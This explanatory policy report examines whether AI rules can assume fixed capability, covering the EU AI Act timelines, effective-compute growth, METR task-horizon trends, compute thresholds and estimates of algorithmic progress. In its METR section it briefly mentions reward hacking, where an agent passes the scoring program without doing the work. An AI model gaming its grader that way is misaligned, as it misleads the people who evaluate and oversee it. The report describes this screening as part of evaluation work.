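# Whether policy can treat AI capability as fixed, and what hardware limits mean for forecasts

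## What does it mean to assume that AI capability is fixed?

Governments write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) before they apply them, and the technology changes in between. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems into risk tiers by intended use and attaches most of its duties to the high-risk tier, which covers uses such as education, employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment of July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported, and other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The earlier of those dates is more than six and a half years after the original proposal.

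Meanwhile, companies began selling AI agents, systems that carry out long sequences of actions towards a goal with little human supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act tacitly rests on assumptions that suit older software: that a regulator can draw a boundary around a system when it goes on sale, that its risks stay roughly stable afterwards, and that responsibility falls to clearly separate human parties. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the drafters deliberately left out the word "agent", but their definition of an AI system, with its "varying levels of autonomy", covers agents anyway. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents fall under the definition, but object that agents are not necessarily classed as high-risk, and that the duties for high-risk systems presuppose a product that does not change.

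A fixed-capability assumption is the premise that what AI can do, or what it takes to do it, will stay the same while a policy applies. This premise is usually unstated.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Today's models learn how to do this from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They learn during training, when an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts influence one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference means using the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Both need computation, or "compute", which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 7.2. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed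 of a chip is its FLOP per second. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

AI capability depends on more than the number of operations used in training, because developers keep finding ways to do more with each one. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date. In an illustration from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would count as 10²⁶ in 2020 terms.

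Capability means what an AI system can do when people use it well. Researchers often measure it with benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. Benchmarks tend to overstate capability, because real work is messier than a test and some models have already seen the test questions in their training data. Performance also depends heavily on conditions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine and lost money. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same set-up at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

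Capability is different from adoption, which is how many people and organisations use the technology, and for what. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and staff training before hospitals use it widely. An official who finds little AI in hospitals today has therefore learned almost nothing about its capability.

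### Fixed level, fixed ratio, fixed rate

Policy debates tend to run together three assumptions that fail in different ways.

Assuming a *fixed level* of AI capability means assuming that AI will continue to succeed and fail at the same tasks as today. Policymakers make this assumption when they classify a system's risk permanently, count on a human reviewer to catch the machine's typical mistakes, or estimate job losses from a list of tasks that AI can currently perform. The British policy institute Chatham House (2023) came close to this assumption when it wrote that AI systems had only imitated narrow facets of human intelligence and could stay ineffectual for some applications "for many years to come". The remark is fair because "could" allows for improvement, but a planner who treats this possibility as a certainty is assuming a fixed level.

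Lists of what AI cannot do carry the same danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, has a list that includes carrying out multi-day projects independently and solving mathematical problems that need novel insight. The report calls such reviews "static snapshots". Anyone who copies the list into a rule that applies in 2028 is predicting that AI will still be unable to do these things then.

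Policymakers can reasonably write rules for today's models without assuming that AI capability is fixed. *How I Approach AI Policy*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, combines two compatible views: existing law can, with some effort, handle the current frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and later systems might have qualitatively different capabilities and risks. Policymakers treat capability as fixed only when they expect rules written for current models to be enough for later systems.

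A subtler assumption is the *fixed ratio*, the premise that a given capability will always need about the same computation or money. Compute thresholds (legal duties that start at a set number of FLOP) rely on it, as do export controls on chips and any scheme that monitors a few rich companies because nobody else can afford to build a dangerous model. Someone who expects rapid AI progress can still make this assumption by accident. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a counterexample from image recognition. Training a program to classify pictures from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

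"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect lowers the investment needed to reach a given performance, so more people can reach it. The performance effect raises the performance that a given investment buys, so the biggest spenders advance too. If a rule sets its threshold at a fixed sum of money or number of operations, the systems at that threshold therefore become more capable each year, and systems as capable as last year's can be built below it.

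The computation needed to train a model of a given capability is falling at an uncertain rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A thousandfold fall would take a little over six years at the lowest rate and about twenty months at the highest. The same paper describes a possible endpoint at which somebody can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip and controls on computation stop working.

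Besides training models more cheaply, developers can get around the cost barrier by building on existing ones. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, gives the example of Vicuna, which a small team made for $300 from a publicly available model and conversations with a leading one. The team claimed performance not far below the best systems of that time. Nobody knew how far such shortcuts could go, and Macgillivray advised against rules that work only if the present market structure lasts.

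Another way to treat AI capability as fixed is to assume a *fixed rate* of progress, so that the recent trend continues. Steady growth is still an assumption, although people who hold it often see themselves as taking change seriously. Electricity plans, phase-in dates for new duties and timetables for building up a regulator before an expected capability arrives all rely on it. So does the familiar projection that the length of software task AI can complete, which has been doubling every seven months, will reach several days by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives that projection alongside four scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, that range from a stall to an acceleration. The OECD analysis treats all four as plausible and compares the stall to passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots.

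Assuming the wrong rate of progress harms policy whether the assumed rate is too high or too low. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, in Tech Policy Press, warns that if progress stalls, policymakers may take the plateau as proof that earlier warnings were false and distrust the next ones, even as computing power keeps getting cheaper and risks build up. If progress speeds up because AI systems take over AI research, years of expected change could happen in months. The Centre for Future Generations, in *The Closing Window for AI Governance*, thinks governance frameworks could then be obsolete within months of taking effect. Trends also run into physical limits. Macgillivray calculated in 2024 that three more model generations at the pace of growth up to GPT-4 would use a large share of all the computing power on Earth. Working out the effect of such a limit requires breaking the growth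 into its components.

### The effective-compute identity

Pilz and colleagues describe a chain with two links. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and operations buy performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms. In their notation *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the investment in dollars, *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. If one treats algorithmic progress as a simple multiplier on operations, the chain becomes a product:

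effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic multiplier

The growth of a product is the product of the growth factors, so:

**growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar × algorithmic progress**

Each term is a yearly multiple, with 2 for a doubling and 1 for no change. In a purely illustrative example, a developer spends $100 million on a training run at 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later, the budget has doubled, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better methods make each operation as effective as three were before. The new run uses 2.8 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP, but matching it with last year's methods would take 8.4 × 10²⁶. The combined yearly multiple is 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4.

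Now suppose investors lose patience and the budget stays flat. The spending factor halves, from 2 to 1.

| Illustrative case | Spending | Operations per dollar | Algorithms | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs grow | 2 | 1.4 | 3 | 8.4× | about 593× |
| Budget flat | 1 | 1.4 | 3 | 4.2× | about 74× |
| Budget flat, algorithms slow too | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8× | about 22× |

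Halving any one of the three factors halves the total for the year. If it stays halved for three years, the total is one-eighth of what it would have been. Even on a frozen budget, effective compute still more than quadruples every year, though its doubling time lengthens from just under four months to just under six. AI can therefore keep improving after spending stops growing, because the other two factors still increase effective compute.

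The identity is only arithmetic, but changing one factor while holding the others fixed can give misleading results. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it reconstructs, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. If that is right, much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from scaling up, and a developer with a flat budget would lose some of the algorithmic factor as well. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links computation and algorithmic progress differently, using a model in which the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much computation researchers can use for experiments. The last row of the table, including the 2, is a guess at the effect either link might have, not a measurement.

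Prices alone also can't separate the factors, because the price of using AI has fallen partly through competition, which reduces sellers' margins without making anything more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove the effects of both competition and cheaper hardware, and attributes the remaining fall, roughly threefold per year, to algorithms.

Effective compute also differs from capability. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, measured by a metric such as the error rate in predicting the next word, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance rises smoothly with computation, but a capability may appear abruptly. The identity also covers only training, and developers have recently got more of their gains from extra computation when models are used.

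### The case against fixed-capability policy

A law takes years to draft, pass and phase in, and its description of AI is out of date from the first day of drafting because researchers need time to test systems and publish what they find. Models can also suddenly do more after release, when customers connect them to new tools or pay for more computation per answer. Developers still know how to build last year's model, and published methods stay published, so AI's capability is unlikely to fall below its level at the time of drafting, and the computation needed to reach that level is unlikely to rise. A rule that treats either one as fixed will nearly always underestimate what AI can do or overestimate the computation it needs.

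Institutions are bad at noticing rapid technological change while it happens. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recall that the International Energy Agency kept predicting for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. They add that a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so one that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably start too late. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that the US Congress may take to act, and worries that even the recent burst of policy is at least a year behind. Amodei sells the technology, and his forecast depends on scaling trends holding for another year or two, which assumes a fixed rate of progress.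 The argument about delay doesn't depend on that forecast. It requires only that capability change materially between drafting and enforcement, and capability plainly did change that much between 2021 and 2026.

Law written for imagined future systems also fails. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to regulate home taping in advance. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, adds that the burdens of such laws come immediately and the benefits come later, if at all. Amodei concedes from Anthropic's experience with its own safety rules that when a rigid list of requirements is written for future models, things that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are missed.

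## How fast is AI capability changing, and is the pace steady?

The harm from assuming that AI capability is fixed depends on how much it changes between the day officials study the technology and the day their rule applies. The best-known measure of that change comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) argued that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. They proposed instead measuring an AI agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

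### From timed experts to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from about a second of work to more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If nobody finishes or tries a task, a researcher estimates its length.

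Next, METR connects an AI model to software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and runs the resulting agent on each task, typically six to eight times. Each run passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious passes for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR writes the probability *p* that an agent succeeds at a task of length *t* as:

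*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the agent's passes and failures as likely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at other success rates. At 80%, for example, it is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

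Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. A success curve with a slope of about 0.6 fits both figures. On that curve, the agent would still finish about 40% of 24-hour tasks but fail nearly one in five one-hour tasks. The 80% figure is more relevant for anyone who needs reliable work.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time a human expert would need for the task, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may do much better or worse on any particular one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

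### What happens during 18 months of delay

METR finds the trend by plotting the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend. Suppose a rule applies 18 months, or about 547 days, after its drafters examine the technology. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(547/*d*) in that time.

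| Models released | Doubling time | Interval | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | none given | about 7× |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 days | about 18× (11× to 35×) |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | none given | about 72× |

The older set of tasks gave almost the same long-run figure, 195.8 days, with an interval of 162 to 223. METR didn't retest the earliest models, so the long-run trend combines new estimates with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

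An official who studied Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 would have seen a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes. On the long-run trend, the horizon 18 months later would be about 37 hours, almost a full working week. On the faster trend since 2023, it would be about 97 hours, or more than two working weeks. The AI Act's high-risk duties for stand-alone systems start much longer than 18 months after the Act was proposed, and over that period even the slower, long-run trend would multiply the horizon by about 5,000.

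Recent growth provides a rough check on these figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new tasks. Opus 4.5, released 18 months later, had a horizon roughly sixty times as long, far above growth by a factor of 7 or 18. Part of that increase may come from how the scale measures difficulty, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even without the growth between 5 and 30 minutes, the horizon grew elevenfold in those 18 months. A planner could reasonably take a factor of 7 as a cautious figure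 and 18 as a central one.

### How far to trust the numbers

The horizon of any particular model is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was much too low.

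The interval is so wide mainly because the test has too few tasks that are hard for the best models. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass so many tasks that their scores barely differentiate them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

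Small choices of method have large effects on these estimates. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because it had scored high on a handful of machine-learning problems. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR thinks 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true value.

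These errors matter less for the growth rate. If every human time were double the true value, correcting the times would halve every horizon and lower the line on the chart without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach each level 131 days later than the chart suggests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The measured growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because their times would make those tasks look easier than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

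The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new tasks gave 131 days. METR attributes the change to lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for recent ones, probably because the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

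### Has progress sped up?

The shorter doubling times for recent models suggest an acceleration, but one can always find a faster stretch in a noisy series by choosing where to start. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, used a stricter test. For four measures of capability, it compared which kind of curve best predicted results not used to fit it.

One measure was METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale. Another was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). The researchers also built one index from several mathematics tests and another from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code. For the mathematics index, they used a logistic formula much like METR's, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly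 depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. This puts models that took different tests on a common scale.

They tried eight curves. The slowest was a straight line, which means steady doubling on METR's logarithmic scale, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a particular date. They fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff, measured its errors on later models, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated this. Their main criterion was the error over the following six months, a test on which a very flexible curve can do badly even if it matches the past.

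On three of the four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. The best predictor across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies began releasing reasoning models in 2024. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because developers started using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) at about the same time.

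WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not been training models for anything like the test's tight limits on attempts and tools. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the researchers might have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model automatically. The acceleration may be much weaker in fields where answers can't be checked this way.

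The faster pace seems to have continued since April. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models had implied. That is a gain of about 20 points in 14 months, then 24 in the next 15. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI has revised its method (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). In a November report on Anthropic, METR put the company's recent progress at about twice its historical rate, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

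A more basic objection is that nobody has a proper unit of capability. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat, while one more point on an AI test has no such fixed meaning. Progress can therefore look steady on one scale and accelerating on another, which is a good reason to distrust statements such as "AI is improving twice as fast". But policymakers rarely need a universal unit, because it is usually enough to know whether AI will be able to do a particular task, such as finding a software flaw or passing an exam, before a rule takes effect.

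The pace depends on which capability is measured. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports what models can do without writing out any reasoning (CoT stands for chain of thought). Across 43 benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes, meaning they succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The horizon of frontier models has doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate it grows 2.8 times in 18 months, compared with 7 or 18 times for agents that can reason at length and use tools.

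### Clean tasks and messy work

METR gives several reasons why an 18-fold longer horizon doesn't mean 18 times as much useful work. Its tasks resemble what a new hire or freelancer with no background knowledge could do in the stated time, and an employee who knows the project would often be much faster. Most jobs involve working with other people and toward goals that no program can score. Agents also did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

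Horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If the trends are parallel, a field at a lower level will reach the same horizon later. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years and five months at the faster rate and three years and seven months at the slower one. An official in such a field would see weak AI today but could face strong AI within a single legislative cycle.

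AI may not be improving at the same rate on work that depends on judgment as on other work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are harder to train for such work because success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weakness on open-ended tasks was unsurprising.

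Companies' internal data point to the same unevenness. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind its figures for agents, because research has many other bottlenecks. A follow-up in November was more mixed. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

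In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from such data that the charts badly mislead. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index to METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes for the same models in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google observes. Naam's figures imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

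This is strong evidence that a benchmark horizon does not describe office work. It is weaker evidence against the measured trend, because Naam compares company data with extrapolated horizons, and METR's warnings already cover much of the gap. An agent with a 12-minute horizon at 80% can also succeed on nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, since Opus 4.6 shows a similar tenfold gap between its 80% and 50% horizons on METR's tasks. Some tasks employees give agents may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. The slow growth is the more important finding, but it is based on only five months of data from one company.

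### When a capability becomes cheap

Many policies concern who can get hold of a capability, and for these, how fast prices fall matters more than where the frontier is. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the equivalent price for any other transformative technology in history. *The Price of Progress* attributed a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms alone. At that rate, a capability that costs $10,000 when officials begin drafting a policy costs about $1,900 after 18 months, and cheaper hardware and competition between sellers would lower the price further.

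Once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, a seller can no longer use price to limit who uses it. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Without human help, it studied security patches that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they fixed, and built attacks on those flaws. A regulator could still require companies to vet customers before giving them access to this capability in closed models, but people who have downloaded GLM 5.3 already have it, and its developer cannot take the copies back.

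For access rules, the most important quantity is the open-model lag, the time between when a capability appears in a closed frontier model and when it appears in an open-weight one. If the lag is shorter than 18 months, people will be able to download everything today's best closed model can do before a rule drafted today takes effect. The danger can grow even if the lag stays constant. If open-weight models always trail by six months and horizons double every 131 days, open-weight horizons are about 2.6 times shorter than the frontier's, but they still grow 18-fold in the 18 months before the rule takes effect.

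### Could progress stall?

METR's trend cannot rule out a plateau, because a curve that eventually levels off looks almost exactly like an exponential in its early years. METR has seen no slowdown in the growth of the time horizon, so it cannot estimate a ceiling, because tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimate.

Leicht's *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024) gave two reasons progress might plateau. Investors could lose patience if AI companies kept needing more money without earning enough. Language models could also turn out to be the wrong technology for important tasks, such as those that require more independent action, and researchers would need time to develop another approach. Progress has since accelerated, especially in agents, so the technical concern looks weaker than it did in 2024, but the financial one is still open.

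Leicht expected any plateau to be temporary, and thought the recovery could be more dangerous than steady growth. Computation would keep getting cheaper during the plateau, so developers could use a great deal of it as soon as a new method appeared. If language models had arrived when computation was already 100 times more cost-efficient, Leicht argued, they would have improved much faster and legislators would have had much less time to respond. Early chatbots did little harm when they failed because hardly anyone depended on them, but after a plateau, hospitals, banks and offices would already have AI built into their systems and could quickly adopt a new generation along with its flaws. The new systems might also fail in unfamiliar ways, and safety methods designed for the old ones might not work on them.

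A plateau could discredit earlier warnings and tempt officials to relax. Leicht therefore advises advocates to say openly that progress might plateau, and governments to give regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the technology themselves.

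## What happens to a rule that fixes a computing threshold?

A compute threshold is the clearest test of the fixed-ratio assumption because it writes the ratio into law as a number. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Companies whose training exceeded it had to tell the government about their training runs, their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

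### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. Training compute is easy to calculate. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its maximum of 312 trillion operations per second does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week, so a run of 10²⁵ takes at least 53,000 chip-weeks. Companies plan runs of that size well in advance, so a regulator can hear about a model before it exists, whereas test scores come only afterwards. Cloud providers can also confirm the figure from their own records without seeing the developer's data or code. Because computation costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million.

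Training compute correlates with capability, and more capable models can generally cause more harm, but both links are loose. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

### How fast the line goes out of date

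Suppose a capability needs *C* FLOP today and better methods divide that requirement by *a* every year. After *t* years it needs

*C*(*t*) = *C* / *a*ᵗ

The requirement has fallen tenfold when *a*ᵗ = 10, or *t* = ln 10 / ln *a*. The last column of the table applies the formula to the two and a half years since the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024.

| Yearly factor *a* | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed in December 2026 for what took 10²⁵ in June 2024 |
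|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 6.4 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 1 year | 3.2 × 10²² |
| 60 | 7 months | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

Even at a factor of 3 a year, a developer could now match a model at the 2024 threshold with about 6% of the computation, and the Commission would no longer presume that the new model poses systemic risk. At a factor of 60, a single A100 could train such a model in two weeks. That is very hard to believe, so a factor of 60 is either too high or can't last for years.

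*The Closing Window* concludes that regulators have to keep lowering a computing threshold if it is meant to catch a particular dangerous capability. They would also have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. There is also no agreement on where the threshold should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would forbid training above a set size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. With methods improving tenfold a year, that thousandfold range equals three years of progress.

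### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay giving researcher Anson Ho's personal view, collects the main estimates of *a*.

| What the estimate compares | Yearly fall in computation | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Many benchmarks combined on one scale, statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
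| The same scale, read directly from the data | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Least computation used to reach each test score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× around an overall guess of 20× |
| Ho's personal best guess, all training included | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the computation needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in computation. Catch-up can be faster because the first model to reach a level can generate training data for smaller ones, and because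 competitors then know that the level is reachable. The catch-up rate determines how quickly a computing threshold aimed at a known danger goes out of date.

The first estimate in the table covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the estimate is based on 231 language models, for which the computation needed halved every 8.4 months. It leaves out later stages, such as training models to reason, which have produced much of the recent progress.

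In an early study, researchers reproduced 15 open-source image-recognition models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Such a result also depends heavily on the performance level chosen as the target, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more computation, which makes the new methods look only modestly better, but it may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes the new methods seem to account for all the progress.

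The estimates also vary because there is little data. MIRI's analysis takes a score on an index of ten benchmarks, finds the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and fits a line through their training compute over time. Repeating this for different scores gives yearly reductions in training compute from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The highest figure is based on less than seven months of releases. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the source of the second and third estimates in the table, warns of a more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly reduction to a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

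A critic of the MIRI analysis on LessWrong suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused its high figures. When the analyst removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* still hold. Developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training computation partly because they use more computation on each answer. Even so, the critic expected the computation needed to reach one recent DeepSeek model's score to fall about 13-fold in the following year, and the analyst thought that quite likely.

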